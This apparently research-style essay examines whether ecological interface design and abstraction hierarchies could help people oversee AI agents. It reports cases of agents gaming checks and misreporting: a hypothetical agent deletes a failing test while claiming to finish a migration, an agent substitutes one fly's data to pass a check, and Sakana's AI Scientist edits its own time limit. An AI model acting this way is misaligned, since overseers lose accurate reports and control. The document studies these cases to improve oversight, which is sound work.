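# Work domain analysis for displays that help people oversee AI agents

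## What a person overseeing an AI agent has to judge

Work domain analysis is a method for describing a system that people have to control. It covers the system's purpose, the laws and limits that govern it, and the means it has, but does not specify who will act on the system or in what order. Analysts usually present the description as an abstraction hierarchy, a model with five levels that run from purpose down to physical detail. Ecological interface design turns such a model into a display that shows the system's constraints directly. Engineers developed both methods for places like power stations and chemical plants, where operators have to cope with unforeseen faults. Researchers have tested the displays mostly in simulated plants.

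People now face a similar task with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over many steps, using tools such as a code runner, a browser or a database. The overseer is the person responsible for judging the agent's work and stopping or correcting it. It is an open question whether an ecological display could help overseers judge an agent's goals, constraints and progress without examining the model's internal computations.

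In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents. One developer brought a representative task, moving a blog from one database program to another. For a job like this, the developer might tell the agent to copy all posts and comments into PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, keep the site working and leave the old database unchanged. The agent might then read the blog's code, write and run a copying script, hit an error over a date format, rewrite the script, run the blog's tests and report that the migration is complete. The chronological record of the agent's messages, written reasoning and tool calls is called a trace. Parts of the trace record events, such as a command and the database's response. Other parts are self-report, meaning anything the agent says about its own goal, reasoning, actions or progress.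 "Migration complete" is self-report, and the developer, who may have spent the last half hour on something else, has to decide whether to believe it.

### How the job has grown

The blog is a small job by current standards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, expresses the size of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. Its staff estimate how long a human expert takes on each test task, then fit a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every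 3.6 months.

The trend deserves more trust than the exact figure. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the usual difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon would have a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

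Even a 12-hour task is more than a working day of human effort, and the agent may finish it much faster, so the overseer has more to judge and less time to follow it. The work still needs judging because, by definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. METR's 27-hour tasks also have checkable answers, which ordinary work seldom has. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

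Few people read along for that long. Several of Park and colleagues' participants left the agent running and turned to other work, and one mentioned watching YouTube. The same researchers studied developers' discussions on Reddit, where one developer described agents that run "for days without interruption". In the first 30 threads they coded by hand, they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring work in progress. Those counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Still, it seems safe to assume that a typical overseer knows the task but arrives late and has not seen most of what happened.

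### What overseers see today

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 publicly available agent systems and identifies six patterns in their interfaces. The pattern most relevant to the overseer's problem shows the agent's thoughts, plans and actions as a sequence next to the chat or the cursor, which the user can follow live or read afterwards. Other controls let the user interrupt the agent, or take over the browser or a single step of the work. Some systems have a "watch mode", in which the agent needs direct supervision on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and collects less from the screen there. Users can also write rules about when the agent must ask for approval, and can inspect and edit its memory, the notes it stores about them. Where an agent can run low-level commands, the interface may show that it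 is working in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the rest of the machine.

Plans can often be revised as well. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists plan previews and "live plan" panes among the standard features of agent interfaces. It also describes users reworking a plan with the agent before the agent starts.

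That is a lot of information, and nearly all of it is about the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that visible reasoning helps only if it is faithful, meaning that the written reasons match the process that produced the action. They also note that too little detail defeats oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Passi and Singh describe a case of too much detail, in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two place names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it and produced a log of 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

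### Goals, constraints and progress

An overseer has to distinguish three meanings of "goal". The assigned goal is what the overseer asked for. The stated goal is what the agent reports it is doing. The goal that the agent's behaviour serves is the outcome its actions promote, and keep promoting when circumstances change. Describing this third goal doesn't imply anything about what the agent wants, if it wants anything. On the blog job, all three may be the same. But suppose the agent fails to convert the comments, writes that it is "finishing the migration", and deletes the test that checks whether comments load. The assigned goal was a complete blog on a new database, and the stated goal sounds the same, but the agent's behaviour serves the goal of a test run with no failures.

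Even the assigned goal leaves out some of what the person wants. A developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", because the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only at review.

A correct result does not show which goal the agent's behaviour served. In a case from Passi and Singh's laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed separately and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the numbers fell within tolerance and passed the automatic check. The scientists found the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. This is a single case from a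 benchmark, but the reasoning applies generally. The output was equally consistent with measuring the group and with producing a file that would pass, and it could have distinguished these goals only if the fly had been less typical.

Constraints need a similar separation between actions the agent is forbidden to take and actions it is unable to take. "Leave the old database alone" is a rule, which a command can still break. If the developer gives the agent a login that can only read the old database, the database program will refuse any attempt to write, and the rule becomes a barrier. In 2024, Sakana AI was testing The AI Scientist, a system for automated research. Passi and Singh report that the team had set time limits on experiments, and when runs exceeded them, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have made the experiment faster. The team had put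 the limit in a place the system could write to, so the limit was only a rule.

An overseer has limited attention, so it helps to know which actions the agent cannot take and which it is able to take but not allowed to. Only the second kind needs watching. Developers already sort things this way informally. Park and colleagues quote one who writes a "change contract" before each job, listing the files the agent may alter, the behaviour expected and the things it must leave alone. Current interfaces give less help in judging whether the barriers are holding. According to Feng and colleagues, many agent developers have chosen to show the agent's thoughts, but few show the condition of the sandbox, such as any sign that activity has leaked out of it.

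Progress is how much of its purpose the work has achieved, which is easy to confuse with how much effort the agent has spent. Elapsed time, tool calls, lines of code and ticked items on a plan all measure effort, and they keep rising even when an agent repeats itself without getting closer to the goal. For the blog, progress might be the share of posts and comments that a reader can open from the new database with their text intact. That share can stay the same through an hour of activity, or fall if a repair to the dates damages the links. Park and colleagues found a developer who had set up "monitors for when my agents get hung". Such monitors detect an agent that has stopped, but not one that is working hard on the wrong thing.

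### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and converts the result back into text. Researchers search those numbers for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or an error in a program, and work out how one pattern influences another. They test their explanation by altering a pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. If this research succeeded completely, it would provide evidence about an agent's aims that does not depend on what the agent writes, which no trace can provide. Overseers may have to work without this evidence because most organisations use the strongest models over the internet and never receive the internal numbers, the analysis requires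 specialists, and the explanations so far cover only part of what a large model computes. Even a complete account of the model would not show whether every comment reached the new database, because that is a fact about the database.

### An older version of the problem

Supervisory control, the study of people who direct and watch automated systems such as autopilots, industrial robots and process plants, began long before there were AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, whose framework Park and colleagues started from, divided the supervisor's work into five stages. The supervisor plans, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors the execution, intervenes when something needs changing, and learns from the episode for next time. An intervention can lead back to new instructions, so the stages form loops.

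Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may worsen the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator usually remains responsible for abnormal conditions, so they step in when conditions are worst and have had little recent practice at running the plant.

Sheridan's machines mostly carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas an agent decides much of how to do the work. When Park and colleagues asked the 19 developers to draw how they supervised, their drawings differed from the five stages. The first round of teaching had merged into planning, because a plan in plain language already served as the instruction, and monitoring had split into watching, waiting and a separate review of the finished work. Passi and Singh describe the change as a delegation of discretion, in which the user hands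 over both the labour and the judgement about which procedure to follow.

Ecological displays came out of this older field as a way to let operators compare what an industrial plant was doing with what it should be doing. The biology laboratory used something similar. In one task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked the analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front leg tips over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong, regardless of what the agent reported. The researcher can see this at a glance, without reading the agent's trace. But the plot can look normal even when every label is attached to the wrong video frame. This can happen if the agent carelessly passes data between Python,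 which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

### Four premises

The case for giving overseers ecological displays rests on four premises, and each of them could be false.

1. **Ecological displays help in process plants.** Operators who use them detect and diagnose faults better than operators with conventional displays, which show components and single measurements. The advantage comes from the way the display presents the plant, and would not appear if operators simply got more sensors or more training.

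2. **Analysts can model an agent's work in the same way.** The system that the agent acts on, its work domain, has purposes, laws, limits and resources that an analyst can describe before anyone knows which steps the agent will take. A boiler obeys physics. A blog obeys its software and its owner's wishes, and the owner may change those wishes halfway through.

3. **The display can get its readings without relying on the agent's word.** For the things that matter most, some measurement exists that the agent neither writes nor can alter, and taking it costs less than redoing the work.

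4. **Overseers would judge agents better with such a display than with what they have now.** Compared with people who use traces, plan panes and stop buttons, they would notice more misdirected goals, broken constraints and hollow progress in the time available, without stopping more agents that were doing their job.

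## How the abstraction hierarchy describes a system

The abstraction hierarchy came out of research on how people find faults. Jens Rasmussen worked in the electronics department of Risø National Laboratory, a Danish nuclear research centre. From the 1960s, the department studied technicians and operators at work. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) reviews the department's influential studies, including the introduction of a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of electronic troubleshooting and power plant control, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries.

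People looking for a fault keep changing how they describe the machine. A technician with a silent radio begins with its purpose (it should play and doesn't), moves to a function (the amplifier receives no signal) and ends with a burnt component. Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) gives the software example of a database, whose implementation nobody cares about until it matters a great deal in an operational problem.

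Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, proposed that a person's knowledge of a complex system can be structured in several levels of abstraction. He argued that designers need an explicit description of the system's functions, arranged in those levels, before they can design consistent databases and displays for the people who control it.

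### Five levels and two axes

Each of the five levels describes the same system in a different vocabulary.

- **Functional purpose** is what the system is for, together with any limits on how it may get there.
- **Abstract function** covers the laws and priorities that every way of achieving the purpose has to respect, such as the conservation of energy.
- **Generalized function** covers the processes at work, such as heating, storing or pumping, whatever equipment performs them.
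- **Physical function** covers the equipment itself, what each item can do and how it is set.
- **Physical form** is the location, appearance and layout of that equipment.

Means-ends links join items on adjacent levels. Following a link up from an item shows why it is there, and following one down shows how it is achieved. An item can have several links in either direction. For example, one pump can serve two functions, and two pumps can serve the same function.

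The second axis, which is optional, runs from the whole system to its parts. An analyst can describe a plant's equipment as one unit, as a few subsystems or as individual valves and pumps. These descriptions differ in detail but are all at the level of physical function, because the kind of thing described changes only between levels.

### A model of DURESS

DURESS (dual reservoir system simulation) is a simulated plant built for experiments, and most laboratory work on ecological displays has used it. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) describes and models the plant. Two streams of water, A and B, can each feed either of two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep the first reservoir at 40 °C and the second at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet a demand set outside the plant. The controls are six valves, two pumps and two heaters. All of them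 act with a delay, and the operator can damage a reservoir by heating it while it is empty.

For the first reservoir, the five levels contain the following.

| Level | Contents for the first reservoir |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water at 40 °C; enough water to meet demand; no spilling, boiling or damage |
| Abstract function | Mass: one source, a store and an outflow. Energy: two sources (incoming water and heater), a store and an outflow |
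| Generalized function | Supplying water, which also cools; supplying heat; storing water and heat; removing water and heat |
| Physical function | Streams A and B, each with a pump and three valves; the heater; the reservoir; the settings of each |
| Physical form | Where these components are, what they look like and how the pipes connect them |

At the level of abstract function, the model consists of two balances. The mass balance is

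dV/dt = (F − D) / ρ

Here V is the volume of water in the reservoir and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. F and D are the masses of water flowing in and out each second, and ρ is the density of water, which converts mass to volume. If more water leaves than enters, the volume falls.

The energy balance has the same form:

dE/dt = P + H − R

E is the heat energy stored in the reservoir. Each second, the incoming water adds energy P, the heater adds energy H, and the outgoing water removes energy R.

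A third equation connects the two balances to the temperature, T:

T = E / (ρcV)

The symbol c is the specific heat capacity of water, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. The equation sets the energy of water at 0 °C to zero.

To see how the equations fit together, suppose the reservoir holds 100 litres at 40 °C, and each second one kilogram of water enters at 10 °C and one kilogram leaves. The incoming water brings in 42 kilowatts and the outgoing water removes 168, so the heater must supply 126 kilowatts to keep the temperature steady.

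The links between the levels show where one action will have two effects. Temperature depends on energy per unit of mass, so the temperature goal is linked to both the mass and energy balances, while the goal of meeting demand is linked only to the mass balance. Changing the volume may therefore disturb the temperature, but changing the heater does not affect the volume, so it makes sense for an operator to settle the volume first. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an earlier study of a similar plant in which most participants worked this out after 12 trials. An analyst can work it out from the model before anyone has run the plant.

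That connection follows from what temperature is, but Vicente and Rasmussen point out that others follow from the design. Because either stream can supply either reservoir, an adjustment meant for one reservoir can change the flow to the other. Giving each reservoir its own stream would remove this side effect, but the operator could no longer supply both reservoirs from one stream when the other fails.

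### Following a leak through the levels

Suppose the first reservoir, with the figures above, cracks and loses 0.2 kilograms of water a second. At first the operator still meets both goals. The reservoir supplies enough water to meet demand, and the temperature stays at 40 °C because the leak removes heat in proportion to the water lost. The problem is visible at the level of abstract function. Measured inflow equals measured outflow, so the volume should be constant, but it is falling by 12 litres a minute.

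Asking why the stored water matters leads up the hierarchy to the plant's purposes. The reservoir will be empty in a little over eight minutes, and then the plant will fail to meet demand and the heater may damage the reservoir.

Asking how the plant stores water leads down the hierarchy to the cause. The flows through the inlet and outlet match their settings, so the fault is probably in the storage function. At the level of physical function, the reservoir stores the water, and at the level of physical form, someone can check for a wet floor. That check is necessary because a faulty flow meter would produce the same discrepancy.

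The "how" question also helps the operator choose a remedy. The operator can replace the lost water from stream A or stream B. But raising the inflow to 1.2 kilograms a second brings in more cold water, and the temperature would gradually fall to 35 °C if the heater setting stayed the same. Holding 40 °C takes about 151 kilowatts instead of 126. The operator can foresee this problem from the links between the temperature goal and both balances.

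Vicente and Rasmussen draw a general rule from cases like this one. The effects of a fault spread up the hierarchy, from equipment to purposes, while the reasons for a properly working part come from the levels above it. For example, the plant fails to meet demand because of a crack, and it has a reservoir in order to meet that demand.

### Four similar-looking descriptions

A task analysis describes what an operator does, traditionally as one sequence of actions for each task. For DURESS, it might list switching on a pump, opening two valves, waiting for water and turning on the heater. If the operator does the steps in another order, or leaves, the sequence no longer describes what is happening, but the balances in the abstraction hierarchy still hold. Vicente and Rasmussen object that displays based on a task analysis suit the chosen sequence and may get in the way of any other.

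A plan broken into subgoals is harder to distinguish from an abstraction hierarchy, because each item in the plan also has a reason above it and a method below it. The difference is that subgoals can be finished. An operator can finish filling a reservoir, but nobody finishes conserving energy, and supplying heat remains a function of the plant for as long as it has a heater. The *Glossary of HCI terms* gives "structural means-ends hierarchy" as another name for the abstraction hierarchy, and "structural" marks this difference. The plan panes in today's agent interfaces are lists of subgoals.

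The standard abstraction hierarchy leaves out whoever or whatever controls the system, although some analysts include automation. Replacing all the staff, or replacing the operator with an automatic controller, would therefore change an organisation chart but not the hierarchy.

In a parts list, each lower item is a piece of the one above it. A valve is a piece of stream A, so that relation belongs to the part-whole axis. The heater is the means of changing one quantity in the energy balance, not a piece of the balance, so a parts list cannot show how the two are related.

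### Faults that nobody foresaw

Operating procedures cover the faults their writers anticipated. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that a work domain model can help with faults they didn't anticipate, for two reasons. Whatever goes wrong, the operator can respond only with the means the plant's design provides, and the model already contains those means. The laws of conservation also still apply during any fault. The model of DURESS has no entry for a leak, but a leak still shows up as a gap in the mass balance, as would a drain valve left open.

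They also accept that a fault may make a property important that the analyst never included. Their example is a person tying shoelaces through two robot arms, guided by 15 meters that show the positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe. If a lace breaks, a reading of its tension would help, but the designer had no reason to provide one. The user of such an instrument has "to trust the designer". The method removes the need to list faults in advance, but somebody still has to choose the right variables.

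Bisantz and Vicente (1994), in *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete*, tested whether a hierarchy contains enough information for this kind of reasoning. They wrote the model of a heated-water process like DURESS as a computer program. Starting from a user's rough description of the plant's state, the program worked through the model using a separate, fairly simple set of reasoning rules that contained no knowledge of the plant. It produced usable lines of reasoning for several types of fault, including difficult ones. This is good evidence that the model contains the information, but experiments with people are needed to show whether operators under pressure would find it.

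### What a model costs and whether analysts agree

In the systematic review *Revue systématique de la littérature sur les domaines de travail*, Moïse, Thomaidis and Guillemette (2019) identify the time and effort needed to build a hierarchy as a continuing difficulty, though they don't quantify either. They suggest reusing published models of similar systems so that analysts don't have to start from scratch. They searched four databases, reduced the results to 115 distinct articles and found usable models in 31 of them, for a total of 32 hierarchies.

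Reusing an existing model would help more with a power station than with overseeing an agent. Eleven of the 32 models describe industrial plants, and seven describe air or rail transport. Only five come from information technology. These include models of an electronic book and a tablet computer, which are of little use to a developer who needs a model of a blog and its database.

An organisation may also offset the cost of the analysis by using it for several purposes. *Work Domain Analysis*, a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, describes the use of cognitive work analysis, the wider method that includes work domain analysis, on major defence projects. The organisation used the method to define training needs for the F/A-18 fighter and to compare competing designs for an early-warning aircraft. A long analysis is practical for projects of that size, but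 for the blog migration it would be practical only if the same model served many jobs on the same system.

The objection about agreement is more serious. If the method leaves too much to judgement, two competent analysts may model the same plant differently, and operators would then see different constraints depending on who did the analysis. Lind (2003), in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, uses power plant examples to argue that the levels and the links between them are vaguely defined. Lind wants more precise definitions and would drop the fixed number of levels, leaving analysts to work out which levels each system needs. Lind acknowledges that more precise definitions will fit fewer kinds of work domain. An analyst who wants to take the method from power stations to software therefore has a reason to keep the definitions loose, even though loose definitions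 make disagreement likely.

Published hierarchies vary in their number of levels. Of the 32 that Moïse and colleagues reviewed, 22 have five levels, six have four and four have three. Half of the 32 also use the part-whole axis. Among the six models of nuclear power plants, four have five levels, one has four and one has three. Similar subject matter therefore did not lead all the analysts to the same structure. This doesn't prove that they disagreed, because the models may cover different equipment for different purposes.

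The names of the levels also vary, with five to seven alternatives for each. Moïse and colleagues regard this flexibility as harmless because they find that the meaning of each level stays the same. Their examples come from the top and bottom levels, where names such as "overall purpose" and "highest level goals" plainly express the same idea. Their claim is harder to accept for the middle levels. Analysts have called the level of abstract function "balances", "priorities and constraints" and "generic control functions", yet people can choose their priorities but cannot violate a balance.

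None of this measures reliability. A proper test would have several analysts model the same system independently, then compare the constraints in their models. Moïse and colleagues could not make that comparison because they kept only the oldest article on each work domain. Lind's criticism is conceptual and offers no such comparison. For DURESS, the risk that analysts would identify different constraints is probably small, since any competent analyst would include the conservation of mass and energy, whatever they called the level. The risk is greater for systems with fewer laws to resolve disagreements between analysts.

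Disagreements between analysts would also be hard to catch later. Vicente and Rasmussen hold that designers should use experiments to choose how a display presents information, but analysis alone to choose its content. Designers who follow that advice may learn from an experiment that operators read a display well without discovering that the model behind it left out a constraint.

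## How ecological interface design turns the model into a display

The model of DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, contains enough information to reveal a leak, but operators can't run a plant from a table and three equations. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out a method for putting such a model on a screen. The display should support every kind of thinking the work demands, without making operators think harder than the task requires. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, a walker can see that a doorway is wide enough to walk through without measuring it.

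Vicente and Rasmussen's 1990 paper on DURESS explains the idea by comparing two measuring instruments. Someone who measures a triangle with a ruler must know a formula and do arithmetic to get its area. A planimeter measures the area of a flat shape directly. Most control rooms had been built like the ruler, with one indicator for each sensor, so operators had to combine the readings in their heads.

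### Three kinds of behaviour and three principles

The 1992 method relies on a distinction that Rasmussen drew in 1983 between three kinds of behaviour.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention once a person has decided to act. An operator who drags a valve's pointer to a new setting doesn't plan the hand movement. Rule-based behaviour applies a rule learnt from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. For example, an operator turns the heater down when the water gets too hot, because that has worked before. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. If a reservoir is emptying although every valve is set correctly, the operator has to use an understanding of the plant to work out what is happening, and think through possible remedies before trying one.

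People can use the same reading in any of these ways, and they find it hard to switch. Rasmussen quotes operators from Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. One of them saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. He concluded that there was too much water because he was interpreting the gauge according to the emergency procedure. The reactor was actually losing water. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications", he told Congress. A colleague testified that they were still trying to find the right procedure, although nobody had written one for that situation.

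Vicente and Rasmussen give one design principle for each kind of behaviour.

1. **Skill-based:** operators should be able to act directly on the display, and its parts should fit together as practised movements do, with small ones inside larger ones. On the DURESS display, operators drag the valve and heater pointers and click on the pumps.
2. **Rule-based:** each constraint in the work domain should have its own cue on the display, and the cue should always mean the same thing. The pressuriser level failed this test, because a high level could accompany either too much water or too little.
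3. **Knowledge-based:** the display should present the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason with a model in front of them instead of one they have to remember.

These principles may conflict, since the quickest graphic to read may not be the best for reasoning. When they do, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) would give up some ease of reading, because operators face the greatest danger when they have to work out something new.

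### From the model to the screen

The designer first chooses variables for each level of the hierarchy. Several sets of variables can describe the same system equally well, but some make its constraints much easier to draw. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, give the example of an aircraft. Pilots normally work with speed and altitude, and the limits on trading one for the other are complicated. If the designer uses energy of motion and energy of height instead, the two add up to the total energy. The controls also become easier to explain, because the throttle changes the total and the control column divides it between speed and height.

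Next, the designer finds the relations among the variables. Some hold within a level, such as the mass balance, and others connect two levels. For instance, if a valve is open and its pump is running, water should be flowing through the valve.

The designer then lists where each value will come from. The table shows this list for one DURESS reservoir, as if the reservoir were part of a real plant.

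| Level | Variables | Source of the values | Form on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Temperature; water demanded | Thermometer; demand set outside the plant | Scales with targets marked |
| Abstract function | Mass and energy entering, stored and leaving | Flow meters and level gauge; energy calculated from flows, temperatures and heater power | Balance graphics |
| Generalized function | Flow in each pipe; heating rate | Flow meters; power meter | Bars |
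| Physical function | Settings of valves, pumps and heater | The controls | Pointers; on/off labels |
| Physical form | Layout and connections | Plant drawings | Plant diagram |

Calculated values can hide faults, because a relation can reveal a fault only if its terms come from independent sources. Suppose the designer omits the outlet flow meter to save money and calculates the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. The mass balance would then always hold, even if the reservoir leaked, and the leak would look like extra demand for water.

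Finally, the designer draws each relation so that a violation is visible. This is easy for a blocked valve. A pointer shows that the valve is open, a bar beside it shows no flow, and the operator can see that the two don't match.

### Emergent features and a leaking reservoir

To show the mass balance, a graphic must combine three measurements. On Vicente and Rasmussen's display, a bar at the top shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a scale at the side shows the volume of water. A line connects the ends of the two bars. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay constant. If the bottom bar is longer, the shape suggests a funnel with a wide outlet, and the volume should fall. The slope of the line shows how fast the volume should change.

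That slope is an emergent feature, a visual property that several measurements produce together and none has alone. It lets the operator see the difference between the two bars without subtracting.

Suppose 10 units of water flow into a reservoir each second and 7 flow out. The content should rise by 3 units a second, and the line leans to show this. If the content rises by only 1 unit a second and the meters are right, the other 2 units are escaping.

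A conventional display would show the inflow, outflow and level, and all three would look normal. The inflow matches the valve settings, the outflow meets the demand, and the level is within its limits and rising, as it should while a reservoir fills. To find the leak, the operator would have to remember that the readings are related, subtract the outflow from the inflow, time the rise in the level and compare the results. If the reservoir held 500 units at the start, it would hold 560 after a minute instead of the expected 680, but the display doesn't show the expected level. The problem would become more obvious later, when the operator cut the inflow to 7 to hold the level steady and the level began to fall.

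The 1990 display makes the leak easier to find, but the operator still has to notice that the level is rising more slowly than the slope implies. This means comparing a tilted line with a moving one, so a small leak would be easy to miss. A designer could improve the graphic by drawing the measured rate of change as a second line from the same starting point. The two lines would coincide while the reservoir was sound and separate when it leaked.

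The display uses another emergent feature to connect the mass and energy balances to the temperature. A horizontal line runs from the energy scale to a diagonal, then turns down to meet the temperature scale. The volume sets the angle of the diagonal. When the temperature drifts, the operator can check whether the diagonal has moved. If it has, the cause is in the mass balance. Otherwise, the operator checks the energy balance to see whether the energy coming in or going out has changed, and then identifies which source is responsible. Each step follows a link in the abstraction hierarchy.

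### Dashboards, alarms, explanations and progress bars

An ordinary dashboard also puts many readings on one screen, but it gives each its own dial or chart. Vicente and Rasmussen warned that replacing wall meters with a computer screen solves nothing if every sensor still has a separate indicator. A dashboard can include a balance, and that part would be an ecological display.

An alarm list depends on conditions that somebody chose in advance. A low-level alarm would not go off during the leak, because the level is rising. An engineer could add an alarm for a gap in the mass balance, which would detect this leak and many other faults, but it would warn the operator without showing the situation. Van Paassen and colleagues describe the same difference in aviation. The usual software calculates how close two aircraft will pass and warns the pilot if the distance is too small. Their display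 marks all the combinations of speed and heading that would bring the aircraft too close together, so the pilot sees the danger and the ways out of it together.

Merging readings into a verdict saves screen space. An interlock, for example, is a safety device that blocks equipment until all of its conditions hold. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, recommends combining these conditions into a single "met" or "unmet", which operators can open to inspect each condition. However, "met" looks the same whether a condition holds comfortably or only just.

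A natural-language explanation, such as "Reservoir 1 is filling normally", is a conclusion drawn from the readings. The reader can't tell from the sentence whether its writer checked the balance. If an agent wrote it, it is a self-report. Users of an ecological display have to trust its designer too, but the designer chose the relations before the job began, without knowing how it would turn out.

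A progress bar shows how much of a planned amount is complete. For the leaking reservoir, it would still move towards full, but more slowly, and it would look the same if the operator had opened the inlet valve less.

### A neat graphic that shows no constraint

A star-shaped chart can show each reading from the reservoir on its own spoke. The designer scales the spokes so that normal values lie at equal distances from the centre, then joins the plotted values with lines. The lines form a regular polygon when every reading is normal and a lopsided one when a reading is abnormal. The chart is tidy, and its symmetry is an emergent feature of the combined readings.

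The polygon display would still miss the leak, because inflow, outflow, level and temperature are all in their normal ranges and so the polygon stays regular. Its shape depends on how the designer ordered and scaled the spokes, and the plant's physics doesn't require it to be regular. An emergent feature is therefore not enough to make a display ecological. A better test is whether the picture would change if a constraint broke while every separate reading stayed within its limits.

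By that test, the plain text "expected +3, measured +1, missing 2" does better than the star chart. It has the right content but in a weak form, because the operator has to read it rather than take it in at a glance.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to designing these displays. *Naive realism*, an article on displays for tasks such as air traffic control, argues that people like realistic pictures and find them intuitive, but that they can be imprecise and lead to poor performance. Operators might prefer a lifelike animation of water rising in a tank to two bars and a line, but the animation would not show the missing water.

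### Misconceptions about the method

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) report that experience with the method, including their own, has led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They want designers to look past the label, and they expect the word "ecological" to become redundant.

Flach (2018) argues in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* that the term refers to a way of studying a work domain and finding representations for it, not to a particular style of graphic. He compares the DURESS display with displays for landing an aircraft, treating patients at risk of heart disease and commanding troops, and the four look nothing alike.

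An ecological display does not have to look simple. The heart-disease display shows the patient's total risk together with every clinical value that contributes to it and the size of each contribution. The accelerator guide instead recommends hiding secondary details until the user asks for them. Flach wants the details and the relations to be visible together, which can produce a crowded screen. Van Paassen and colleagues found that their displays quickly became complex when they tried to show the effects of many possible manoeuvres. To keep the aircraft display usable, they assumed that pilots turn in the customary way. Such assumptions can introduce errors. An early version treated turns as instantaneous, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the marked danger zone might not have avoided the conflict.

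Flach considers it useful but insufficient to interview operators about how they picture the system, because the display should improve their understanding instead of copying it. For example, the idea for the energy-based landing display came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they worked with energy. Most pilots doubted that the display would help them.

A good display does not replace training, and it is risky to believe that it does. Vicente and Rasmussen designed for experienced, rigorously trained operators, and wrote that in real systems the interface alone "will not do the job". Operators need a general understanding of the plant because they cannot have practised handling a new fault. A display may help them gain that understanding sooner. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) found that people learning to fly with an ecological display did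 better at first than a control group, although both groups eventually reached about the same level.

Untrained users can also learn shallow rules from an ecological display. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) describes this risk for a display that shows air traffic controllers a zone of speeds and headings that would cause a conflict. A novice could learn to move the aircraft's marker out of the zone by the nearest route, without considering why the zone is there. That might send a slow aircraft in front of a faster one, when passing behind it is safer. The researchers therefore taught their students five standard ways to resolve conflicts before letting them use the display.

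## Experiments with ecological displays in process control

The first premise was that ecological displays help operators in process plants because of how they present the plant. Researchers can test fairly easily whether the displays help by comparing operators' results with a new display and an old one. But if the new display also contains more information, a better result does not show whether the presentation or the added information made the difference.

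### Early trials on DURESS

Much of the laboratory work compares two displays for DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. The conventional display is a plant diagram with physical information, such as the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters. The ecological display adds functional information to this diagram, including graphics for the mass and energy balances.

In a 1992 experiment, Vicente had the same people use both displays. Vicente and Torenvliet report in *The Earth is spherical (p < 0.05)* that in one analysis, 11 of the 12 experts performed better with the ecological display. If the display made no difference, a split that uneven would occur in about one in 160 experiments. Vicente and Torenvliet recommend counting how many people perform better as well as comparing averages, because a new control room could raise average performance and still make half its operators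 perform worse.

Averages are especially risky when there are few participants. In a six-month study, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente averaged the completion times of six participants and found that a smooth learning curve accounted for 74 per cent of the variation. But Vicente and Torenvliet show that the same type of curve fitted one participant's times badly. An average over so few people, including one that favours a display, may describe none of them.

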